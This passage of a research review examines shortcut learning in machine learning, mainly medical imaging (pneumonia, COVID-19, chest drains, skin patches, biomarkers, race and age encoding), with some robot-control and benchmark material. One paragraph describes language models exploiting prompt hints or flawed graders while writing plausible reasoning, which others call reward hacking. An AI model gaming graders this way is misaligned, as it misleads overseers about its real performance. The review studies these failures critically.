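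Gerigk and colleagues blocked connections inside the models and found that the visual cue affected the planned action in the early layers of every model they examined this way. Later layers used the instruction to correct this in SmolVLA, but only weakly in π0.

Each experiment involved only two tasks, and the results for the real robot come from one training run per model, with 40 crossed trials. The cues always matched the instructions in training, so following the cue worked as well as following the instruction. Real collections of robot demonstrations probably contain at least some exceptions.

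### Whether "shortcut" means the same in each field

The best experiments in all three fields have the same design. Two sources of information agree in training, and researchers make them disagree in testing to see which one the model follows. They have done this with images of waterbirds on land, negated claims and crossed instructions.

These studies differ more in what they mean by "shortcut" than in their design. The forest behind a gull and the towel behind a cup are irrelevant to the task. In HotpotQA, however, the sentence that a model finds by matching words does contain the answer, and a careful reader would need it too. The shortcut there is to skip a step. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, by Steinmann and colleagues, defines a shortcut as requiring an irrelevant feature. That definition fits the horse tag well but covers HotpotQA only if word overlap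 counts as such a feature.

Research on language models has broadened the term further. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses "shortcut reasoning" for a model that exploits a hint in its prompt, or a flaw in the program that grades its answers, while writing out plausible steps. This meaning does not require a correlation in the training data, because a model could use a hint the first time it encountered one. Other researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits a flawed grader. Lapuschkin and colleagues described a similar case in 2019, in which a network playing Atari pinball nudged the table to keep the ball scoring and never used the flippers.

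*When Confidence Rises Too Early* counts an answer as shortcut reasoning if it passes with the hint or flaw present and fails once that is removed. This test requires deciding beforehand that the hint is not a legitimate part of the problem, because a good model would also fail if a necessary fact were removed from the question. Robot control largely avoids this problem because the user's instruction states the intended task.

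## Chest radiographs

The best-known medical examples of shortcut learning come from chest X-rays, partly because researchers have so many of these images. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) credits large public collections with making modern chest X-ray classification possible. One of these collections, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 images from a single American hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. A Spanish collection, PadChest, has more than 160,000.

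The labels usually come from radiologists' written reports, and the same label can mean different things at different hospitals. For the NIH images, a program applied handwritten rules to the reports. For images from a network of hospitals in Indiana, curators read the reports. For Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, Zech and colleagues labelled 405 reports themselves and trained a program to label the rest. They counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than was used for the other two sets of images.

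The images also contain visible marks of their origin. Technicians place a metal token in the corner to show the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Patients too ill to go to the radiology department are X-rayed with a portable scanner, which may add its own text to the image.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 X-rays: 112,120 from NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The team trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, and kept the Indiana images for external tests. The table gives the AUC on each test set.

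| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set but 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The pooled score can be higher because AUC measures how often a patient with pneumonia is ranked above a patient without it. With these prevalences, about 73% of such pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of those pairs right without detecting pneumonia, which is why sorting by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

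To do this, a network has to recognise the hospital. A network trained for that purpose correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens helped, but covering them would not have prevented the network from recognising the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

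A network could even distinguish two departments within Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the department was also a shortcut opportunity. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's images with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they reviewed the images afterwards. A hospital therefore does not avoid the problem by training a network only on its own patients.

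This evidence does not prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital an image came from to make its predictions. To test that, the study used five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had the same overall rate of pneumonia (5%), but the cases were divided differently between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
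| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on images from familiar hospitals. Only the prevalence differed by design, so this is good evidence that the networks used that difference. The decline at Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC at Indiana, but the shortcut made its AUC of 0.931 on familiar hospitals a very misleading estimate of how well it would do elsewhere.

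### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A different shortcut comes from treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. Many of the NIH images labelled as pneumothorax show such a drain, so a network can detect the drain instead of the disease. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) cites Oakden-Rayner and colleagues for showing that drains affect how networks classify pneumothorax.

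A program can have a high AUC overall but do no better than chance on an important group of patients. Suppose 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain and 2% of other patients do. A program that looks only for drains then has an AUC of 0.89. Among patients without a drain, it ranks everyone equally, so its AUC is 0.5. A diagnosis would be most useful for these patients, since doctors have already found and treated most of the others. Zech and colleagues give the example of an emergency department, where such a network might miss patients because nobody has treated them yet.

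Drains are common across hospitals, unlike a particular style of metal token, so a test on X-rays from another hospital might not expose the shortcut. Zech and colleagues write that models relying on common medical practice "may even generalize well" and still be of little use. To detect the problem, researchers have to score the model separately on patients with and without drains, which requires a record of who has one.

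### COVID-19 and worst-case confounding

In early 2020 many groups wanted to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, but few images of the new disease were available. They commonly took positive examples from one source and negative examples from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated this approach and examined what the resulting networks had learned.

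Dataset I combined the 112,120 NIH images, all negative for COVID-19, with 408 images that volunteers gathered from scientific publications and websites, 312 of them positive. Dataset II, which was meant to be fairer, took its 96,270 negative images from PadChest and its 1,596 positive ones from BIMCV-COVID-19+, a collection from the same region of Spain. But PadChest came from one hospital and BIMCV-COVID-19+ from several, and the two covered different periods.

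DeGrave and colleagues call this near worst-case confounding, because any systematic difference between the sources predicts the disease almost perfectly. A network that relied only on the source would make no mistakes in training on Dataset II, and sorting Dataset I by source alone would give an AUC above 0.999. Methods that teach a network to ignore the source of an image cannot help with either dataset, since ignoring the source would also mean ignoring the label. At Mount Sinai, by contrast, most patients did not have pneumonia, so a network that relied only on the hospital would make many mistakes in training.

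They trained DenseNet-121, a network that several of the earlier studies had used, on each dataset and tested it on both. These are the AUCs in the October 2020 version of the preprint:

| Training data | Internal test | External test (the other dataset) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

DeGrave and colleagues write that the first network lost half its performance. This makes sense if performance means the margin over chance, which fell from 0.49 to 0.26. The second network lost more, although its images came from a single region.

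They also tested other possible causes of this drop. Two simpler models did no better outside their own dataset, so the drop was probably not due to very flexible networks being especially prone to learning shortcuts. Predicting 14 other findings along with COVID-19 probably didn't cause it either, because networks that predicted only COVID-19 had a similar drop.

The third possibility was that "positive" meant different things in the two datasets. Images from publications probably show visible signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have a normal X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted possible signs of the disease. The AUC was then 0.973 on the internal test and 0.74 on the external one, so the difference in labels explains little of the gap.

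### Heatmaps, generated images and swapped markers

DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps to find out what the networks used instead. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the diaphragm, the image's edges and corners, arrows drawn on the image, or the markers for left and right. Radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19 in these other places.

They also trained a pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as real disease would, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class. This confirms that the alterations included features the classifiers relied on, but it doesn't identify those features, because the networks changed the lungs and the markers together.

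To separate the effect of the markers from that of the rest of the image, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray by hand and left everything else unchanged. The network outputs the log odds of COVID-19, the natural logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. For the negative X-ray, the log odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, so the estimated probability went from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive X-ray, the log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, so the network still classified it as positive, with a probability of about 99%.

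As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the model's output for the positive X-ray as much as swapping the marker did, and only about four raised its output for the negative X-ray as much. In a similar test, they moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where shoulders tended to appear in images from the positive source. This multiplied the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 by more than 600, though it still classified the image as negative.

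As with the horse tag, the edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps. They also show that the marker was not the only cue, since the model still classified the positive X-ray as positive without its marker.

At least one of the models the researchers criticised, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research, according to a news article from their department, the Allen School (2021). DeGrave thought doctors rarely or never used such models clinically, since they normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

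DeGrave and Janizek advise that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative images, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The pneumonia experiment suggests that this is necessary but not sufficient. Both hospitals in that experiment supplied both kinds of image, and the networks still used the hospital as a cue whenever the proportion of positive images differed between them.

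### Shortcuts that pass an external test

Both networks did better than chance on the other dataset, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70. DeGrave and colleagues warn that these scores may not reflect real signs of disease, because a shortcut that works in both datasets would also raise the external score. They found that networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction in which the X-ray beam crossed the body, did almost as well on the other dataset as on their own, with AUCs of at least 0.949.

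However, recognising a property in a new hospital helps a network only if the property is associated with the disease there in the same direction as in the training data. The beam's direction did not meet this condition. In Dataset II, the beam ran from front to back in 58.1% of images from the COVID-19 source and 4.7% of the others. In Dataset I, the figures were 26.0% and 40.0%, so this cue would have misled a network that had learned it from Dataset II. Sex was associated with the disease in the same direction in both datasets, but sorting patients by sex alone would give an AUC of only about 0.54.

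The patient's position is a better example. The shoulder test showed that a network used it, and average images from the four sources show similar differences in position in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance. This is plausible, since about half of the margin over chance disappeared on the external test and positioning probably explains some of what remained. But they did not measure how much positioning explains, and an AUC cannot be neatly divided into the contributions of different features.

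An invented mark that every hospital in a country used was a hard case for the 2020 definition, and patient position and chest drains are real examples of the same problem. Bellamy and colleagues' causal definition would not count the drain as a shortcut feature either, because the disease leads to the drain in every hospital that uses drains. Yet these are some of the cases doctors would most want to know about.

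Testing a network on edited images and scoring it separately on untreated patients would expose such shortcuts, but whether these tests matter depends on the network's purpose. A network could reasonably use chest drains to count past cases of pneumothorax in an archive, but not to alert doctors to new ones. In the Allen School article, DeGrave similarly says that the age shortcut is "not wrong per se" but is unexpected and hidden. A doctor who has already considered the patient's age could then count it twice.

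### X-rays without lungs

Sourget and colleagues looked for shortcuts without guessing in advance what they were. They used outlines of the lungs to make four altered versions of each of 93,203 PadChest images. Two versions showed only the lungs, cut out along the outline or as a rectangle, and two showed everything except the lungs. They trained networks to recognise five conditions, including pneumonia, pneumothorax and effusion (fluid around the lungs).

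Networks trained and tested on images with the whole rectangle blacked out still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth and sex and the beam direction had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.77 across conditions. The rest of the image therefore contains considerable information about the label.

A network trained on images without lungs can only use the surroundings, so this result only establishes a shortcut opportunity. Stronger evidence comes from networks trained on complete images. For all five conditions, they did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. With only the exact outline of the lungs visible, they were close to chance or below it for pneumonia, effusion and one other condition.

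Some of this has explanations other than shortcut learning. An enlarged heart, another of the five conditions, lies outside the lungs, and fluid collects around their edges. Cutting along the outline may also disturb features at the border, and a network that was not trained on images of lungs against a black background might fail for that reason alone. Scores rose considerably when Sourget and colleagues showed the whole rectangle around the lungs. But pneumonia is a disease of the lungs themselves, and the networks still recognised it better than chance until the mask covered the entire image.

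The same procedure gave a more reassuring result for 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Networks trained to detect glaucoma had an AUC of 0.78 when trained and tested on the optic disc alone, where doctors look for the disease. Without the disc, the AUCs were 0.58 and 0.44. Masking therefore does not make every network appear to rely on shortcuts.

Researchers still use mixed collections. In an August 2026 paper, Batchuluun and colleagues trained a network on a COVID-19 database that combines images from several hospitals, countries and earlier datasets, and they took their test images from the same database. They used lung outlines during training to discourage the network from relying on the background. But images from different sources can also differ inside the lungs, and an i.i.d. test cannot show whether the network has learned those differences. *Training certified detectives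 to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for two such differences, contrast and sharpness, in BIMCV-COVID-19+ and other collections.

### Answers without an image

Large multimodal models, which accept both text and images, can answer written questions about an X-ray. In *Mirage*, a preprint from March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues gave four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six benchmarks without the pictures or videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy, and the medical benchmarks were the most affected.

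These percentages exaggerate the effect because they don't subtract what guessing would achieve. On yes-or-no questions about X-rays, a model that is right 80% of the time with the image and guesses without it would keep 62.5% of its accuracy. The results on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 five-option medical questions, are easier to interpret. GPT-5.1 answered 65.5% correctly with the images and 43.9% without them. Random guessing would give 20%, so the text alone accounted for about half of the model's margin over guessing.

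Asadi and colleagues also state that every model got more of its accuracy from the text than from adding the images. Their counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 37.9% on the same questions without images and 77.8% with them.

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays from four American health systems. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 of the questions and answers. On test questions that were not public, it outperformed all the large multimodal models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The small model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the answers.

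The large models also described images that did not exist, giving confident visual details in response to 200 questions about missing pictures more than 60% of the time on average. One model diagnosed a stroke from a nonexistent brain scan. In a separate test of medical diagnoses, Gemini 3 Pro often reported serious diseases, though the prompt falsely stated that an image was attached. Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate* quotes Hongye Zeng, a UCLA researcher who was not involved, calling for tests of whether AI is "seeing" disease or just "reading" the clinical context.

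The small model's result is an example of shortcut learning. The model learned patterns in the questions that predict the answers, passed a test with the same patterns, and could not have used the X-rays that the questions were about. The result also shows a flaw in the benchmark, because too many answers could be predicted from the questions alone.

For the large models, the evidence mainly suggests that the benchmarks are flawed. A good radiologist could also answer some questions from the patient's history and knowledge of which diseases are common, but would still examine the X-ray if there was one. The models may also have answered some questions correctly because they memorised them from the training data, which is not a shortcut. Inventing an image when none is supplied is a serious failure, but it doesn't show what a model relies on when it has one.

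Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, this left 240 of 1,042 questions. With the images restored, the three models scored between 15.4% and 23.2% on these questions, about the same as guessing among five options, compared with 61.5% to 68.8% on the full set. This suggests that the images added little on questions the models had not answered correctly from the text alone.

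But the remaining questions may be harder, and the models still scored 39.1% to 52.3% on MedXpertQA-MM after the same procedure. A more direct test would keep each question but replace its X-ray with one from another patient for which a different answer is correct, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers.

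## Skin lesions, tissue slides and patient characteristics

Researchers use "shortcut learning" both for models that rely on features unrelated to disease, such as a hospital's metal marker on an X-ray, and for models that rely on features informative about it, such as a patient's age or a tumour's grade. Few people would object to calling the marker a shortcut feature, but the term becomes harder to apply as the feature becomes more medically meaningful.

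### Coloured patches beside moles

The ISIC archive, a public collection of skin photographs, offers a clear opportunity for shortcut learning. Many of its pictures include a colour chart, seen as a bright elliptical patch next to the lesion. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) found patches in 46% of 19,298 pictures of benign lesions and in none of 2,506 pictures of malignant ones.

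They trained VGG16, a standard image network, on 80% of the pictures and edited the rest to see how its predictions changed. To remove a patch, they masked it and filled the hole with artificial skin using a second network, which they had trained only on pictures without patches so that it would learn to generate only skin. To add a patch, they cut one out of a benign picture and pasted it into a malignant one. They discarded pictures in which the patch covered part of the lesion, which left 361.

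They trained another copy of the classifier after replacing every patch in the training data with artificial skin. The table gives the share of pictures each classifier got right.

| Test pictures | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, never had a patch | 53.7% | 58.6% |
| Benign, with patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, patch removed | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, unedited | 88.6% | 83.9% |
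| Malignant, patch added | 19.1% | 51.2% |

Adding a patch changed the original classifier's answer from malignant to benign in 69.5% of the malignant pictures, which is 78% of those it had classified correctly. In a clinic, these would be missed cancers. An i.i.d. test could not reveal the problem, because no malignant picture in the archive has a patch.

The patches also made the classifier look better than it was. It recognised 75.0% of all benign lesions in the test set, but only 53.7% of those without a patch. Part of this difference has another cause, since it still recognised 78.8% of the lesions pictured with patches after the patches were removed. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may be more common beside clearly benign lesions.

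The retrained classifier had never seen a patch in training, so it could not have learned to associate patches with benign lesions. Adding one still changed its answer in 33.5% of malignant pictures. Filling the same area with artificial skin had no such effect, so the patch had not simply hidden something important. The network may respond unpredictably to unfamiliar objects. If so, the shortcut may not explain all of the original classifier's errors.

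### Mutations on tissue slides

A colour chart is clearly not evidence about cancer, but it is less clear whether a model is using a shortcut when it predicts one property of a tumour from another. Doctors choose some cancer treatments by biomarkers, such as a mutation in a particular gene. Finding a mutation requires a molecular test, so researchers have trained networks to predict biomarkers from the stained tissue slides that hospitals already prepare.

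*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2026), a study led by Muhammad Dawood, compares real models with an "ideal" one that predicts a biomarker only from that biomarker's own effects on the tissue. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

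The main example is the gene BRAF. In colorectal cancer, BRAF mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repetitive stretches of DNA. A network can therefore predict BRAF mutations fairly well by recognising the appearance of tumours with MSI.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tumours, 200 have MSI, and BRAF is mutated in 100 of those 200 but in only 40 of the other 800. A program that detects MSI perfectly but uses no other information about BRAF would still have an AUC of 0.80 for BRAF mutations. Its AUC would be 0.5 both among tumours with MSI and among those without it.

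Dawood and colleagues looked for this pattern by testing models within subgroups, such as tumours with MSI or high-grade breast cancers. Accuracy fell substantially, as the University of Warwick reported in its March 2026 statement *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*.

This is good evidence that the models' predictions depended on the other features, but not that they depended only on those features. A network that weighted MSI and the direct signs of a BRAF mutation correctly would also do worse within subgroups, because MSI could no longer help it there. Some subgroups may also be harder to classify for other reasons.

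A stronger criticism comes from comparing the networks with tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks under a microscope. For some biomarkers, the networks scored just over 80%, while grade alone scored around 75%. If guessing would score 50%, grade alone achieves about five sixths of the networks' improvement over guessing. A hospital that already has the grade would gain little from such a network.

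Relying on MSI can also lead to the wrong treatment. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes a warning from the study that a model can have a high overall AUC but be clinically useless if it cannot distinguish MSI from a BRAF mutation, since the two are treated differently.

### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Models can use features like these because a medical image records much more than the disease. In 2024 Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and a colleague demonstrated this by training ResNet18, a small image network, on a deliberately absurd task, predicting from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

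The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project with several clinical sites. The networks took some of their cues from differences between the sites and their X-ray equipment. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that removing such cues helped only slightly, because the networks then used others. The networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

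The 2020 definition doesn't fit this experiment well, because it compares the learned rule with an intended solution, and this experiment has none. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) goes too far in stating that the task should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding. On average, men drink more beer than women and have larger knees, so a person who could judge sex from an X-ray would also do better than chance. The networks may have used some real facts about the patients as well as the accidental differences between sites.

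Hill and colleagues caution that their experiment reveals only shortcut opportunities, not how often medical models take them.

### Reading race from an image

The same caution applies to the more disturbing finding that networks can predict a patient's race from X-rays, which radiologists generally believe they cannot do themselves. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

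The researchers could not find out how the networks recognised race. Body mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The networks still recognised race when the researchers removed the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, or filtered it until a person could no longer make out any anatomy. They could usually recognise race almost as well from one ninth of an X-ray as from the whole image.

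Ultrasound videos of the heart gave a different result. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks predicted age and sex well, even at other institutions, but they predicted race less accurately and did not generalize well to other institutions on that task. The study concludes that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. This suggests that race is not equally visible in every kind of scan, but it does not refute the X-ray result, since X-rays and ultrasound show different things.

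### Testing whether a model uses what it encodes

A model encodes an attribute if someone can recover the attribute from the model's internal features. A network trained only to detect disease may encode a patient's age without using it to make a diagnosis. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) designed a test to distinguish models that use an attribute from those that only encode it.

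Their test, ShorT, changes how strongly a network encodes age and checks whether the network's fairness changes too. The network uses the same internal features to predict the disease and the patient's age. During training, the researchers multiply the age prediction's effect on these features by a chosen number. A positive number makes the features more informative about age, and a negative one makes them less informative. They trained 125 networks, five for each of 25 values.

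To measure how much information about age each network encoded, the researchers froze its features and fitted a linear model to predict age from them. The average error was 11.9 years for networks trained only to detect effusion, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age.

To measure unfairness, they estimated how quickly two rates changed with age: the share of sick patients the network flagged and the share of healthy patients it flagged by mistake. They averaged the two slopes, ignoring their signs, to get a number s. Over an age difference of Δa years, performance changes by a factor of about

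e^(s × Δa)

so an s of 0.02 means a change of about 22% per decade.

If age is a shortcut, networks with less information about age should be fairer, so the error in predicting age should correlate negatively with s across the 125 networks. Brown and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and on photographs of skin conditions. They also removed some X-rays to make one dataset in which effusion was strongly linked to age and another in which it was not.

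| Condition and data | Difference in average age, with and without the condition | Correlation of age error with unfairness | Their conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | Shortcut |
| Effusion, stronger link to age | 11.2 years | −0.668 | Shortcut |
| Effusion, link removed | About 0 | 0.116 | No shortcut found |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | No shortcut found |

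The effusion results are convincing because the correlation grew when the researchers strengthened the link with age and disappeared when they removed that link. The results also show that how well a network encodes age is a poor guide to how much its performance varies with age. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, performance changed by 1.6% per decade after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the biased data.

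The acne result is less clear. The classifier missed more cases in older patients, but Brown and colleagues looked for the cause elsewhere because the correlation (−0.177) was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). However, it is not very different from the −0.224 they counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data. The safest conclusion is that age encoding explains at most a small part of why the classifier missed more acne cases in older patients.

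They applied the same test to race, using networks that detect enlarged hearts. Networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair, and some of the fairer networks were just as accurate as the original network. This is the easiest kind of case to judge, because using race brought no benefit.

Age can be a real cause of disease, so Brown and colleagues could not treat every use of it as a mistake and had to change the definition of shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes a model less fair without improving its performance "considerably", and they let the user decide how much is considerable. In the original effusion data, reducing the age information made networks slightly fairer but also less accurate, so two hospitals could apply the definition to the same networks and disagree about whether they had learned a shortcut.

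The new definition is also narrower than the old one. If a network relied on a hospital marker that was equally common at every age, its errors might affect young and old patients equally, and a test of fairness by age would miss the problem.

### Removing demographic information

Removing information about age or race might stop a model from using it as a shortcut. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), examined whether this remedy works in new hospitals. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, using several methods meant to improve fairness, and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

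On the Boston data, the rate at which ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Some of the remedies closed this gap with little loss of AUC. But the fairer networks often gave less reliable probabilities, and how well the stated risk matched the actual risk varied more between groups.

Fairness on the Boston data did not reliably predict fairness on other data. Yang and colleagues compared the two for 16 combinations of condition and patient characteristic. In five of them, networks that were fairer on the Boston data tended to be less fair on the other data, and in another three the relationship was positive but weak. For example, one network trained on a Californian collection misclassified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate on data from that collection. On the Boston data, the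 rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men.

On average, choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information worked better than choosing the one that was fairest in Boston. The training method that worked best for new hospitals also discouraged the network from encoding this information. These averages cover 42 combinations of dataset, condition and characteristic, but many of the combinations share the same images, so the averages are weaker evidence than 42 independent combinations would provide.

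*Drop the shortcuts* (2024) also reports that altering chest X-rays and brain scans to disguise patients' characteristics improved fairness. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) removed whatever information about age, sex and race a linear method could detect in the features of chest X-ray models. Age-related gaps in underdiagnosis shrank, though they measured this on patients from the same collection.

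Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that complete removal can create new unfairness. If a model's features contain no information at all about group membership, the model must flag the same share of patients in every group. When a disease is more common in one group, that forces it to make mistakes. For two groups with prevalences π₀ and π₁, the error rates e₀ and e₁ must satisfy

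e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

If 30% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease, the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, even if the disease is perfectly visible on the image.

Their experiments support this. On Adult, a standard set of census records, full removal lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.79 and widened the gap in error rates between groups from 0.28 to 0.40. A milder method, which hides group membership only among people with the same outcome, kept the AUC at 0.86 and narrowed the gap to 0.08. This method can still do harm if one group tends to have more severe disease, because it also hides that difference.

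These findings may be compatible with those from Boston. Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known methods fail to remove demographic information completely, and they suspect that earlier successes depended on the removal being incomplete. Reducing a model's reliance on age or race may help even when eliminating it would not.

### When using age is good medicine

One argument for letting a model use age is that doctors have good reason to use it too. As an invented example, suppose a disease affects 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones, and a shadow on the X-ray is ten times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. An older patient with the shadow then has a 71% chance of having the disease, and a younger patient with it has a 34% chance. A model that ignored age would give both patients the same estimate, which would be too low for the older patient and too high for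 the younger one.

The objection is that the harm falls on unusual patients. If the model flags everyone with a risk above 50%, it will flag every older patient with the shadow but no younger patients with it, although a third of those younger patients are sick. Brown and colleagues give the examples of men with breast cancer and dark-skinned people with melanoma. The model's probabilities are correct in the invented example, so the failure comes from applying a single cut-off. The hospital could lower the cut-off for everyone or only for younger patients.

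An unequal error rate is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned a shortcut. Something else has to be wrong, and there are at least two possibilities. The first is that the model gives age more weight than the data justify and neglects the shadow, which Brown and colleagues describe as stereotyping. Hermann and colleagues measured this excess weight in artificial data by comparing networks with an optimal classifier. Nobody knows the optimal classifier for real X-rays, so researchers can only look for signs of excess, such as finding other networks that use age less and are just as accurate.

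The link between age and disease can also change. At a hospital where 10% of patients of every age have the disease, a patient with the shadow has a 53% risk at any age. A model trained on the old figures would still report 71% for older patients and 34% for younger ones, and would miss the younger patients even though their risk is just as high. Bellamy and colleagues' causal definition would count age as a shortcut feature at this hospital but not at the first one.

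The answer also depends on what the doctor already knows. As with the COVID-19 models, a doctor who already knows the patient's age may count it twice. The same applies to tissue slides. Kim Branson, a co-author of the pathology study, argues that a model which adds nothing to the pathologist's grade has only "automated a shortcut". That criticism is fair for a hospital with a pathologist, but where pathologists are scarce, a program that estimated grade well could be very useful, provided its makers said that it estimates grade.

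MSI is informative about BRAF, so a laboratory could reasonably use it to decide which tumours to test first. According to the University of Warwick statement, such uses, including triage and screening, are acceptable. Replacing the molecular test is harder to justify, because the test matters most for patients whose tumours do not follow the usual pattern, and a model that relies on that pattern will be wrong about those patients.

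Race is the hardest characteristic to defend as a medical cue. Brown and colleagues treat it as a social category and consider any use of it likely to be a shortcut. Yang and colleagues note that it can affect disease indirectly, for example through poverty, and leave the decision whether to use it to the people who deploy the model. Ignoring race could then make predictions less accurate for the group with more disease. But these indirect links vary between places and over time, and a hospital that wants to account for poverty would do better to record it than to let a network infer it from race.

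## Detecting and removing shortcuts

Some detection tools look for features that predict the label, and others check which of those features a model uses. A person still has to decide which ones it should use, such as whether a hospital should let a model use a patient's age. Removing a shortcut depends on the same decision, and most removal methods also require information about which training examples contain the shortcut feature.

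### What researchers have to assume

In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) propose a method that needs an auxiliary label for each training image, recording the suspected shortcut feature, such as the type of background in a photograph of an animal. They assume that changing the background would not change the correct answer, that the image contains all the evidence the animal itself provides, and that every combination of animal and background occurs in the training data. They also assume that only the link between animal and background will change in deployment, so their guarantee no longer applies if the new photographs are also blurrier.

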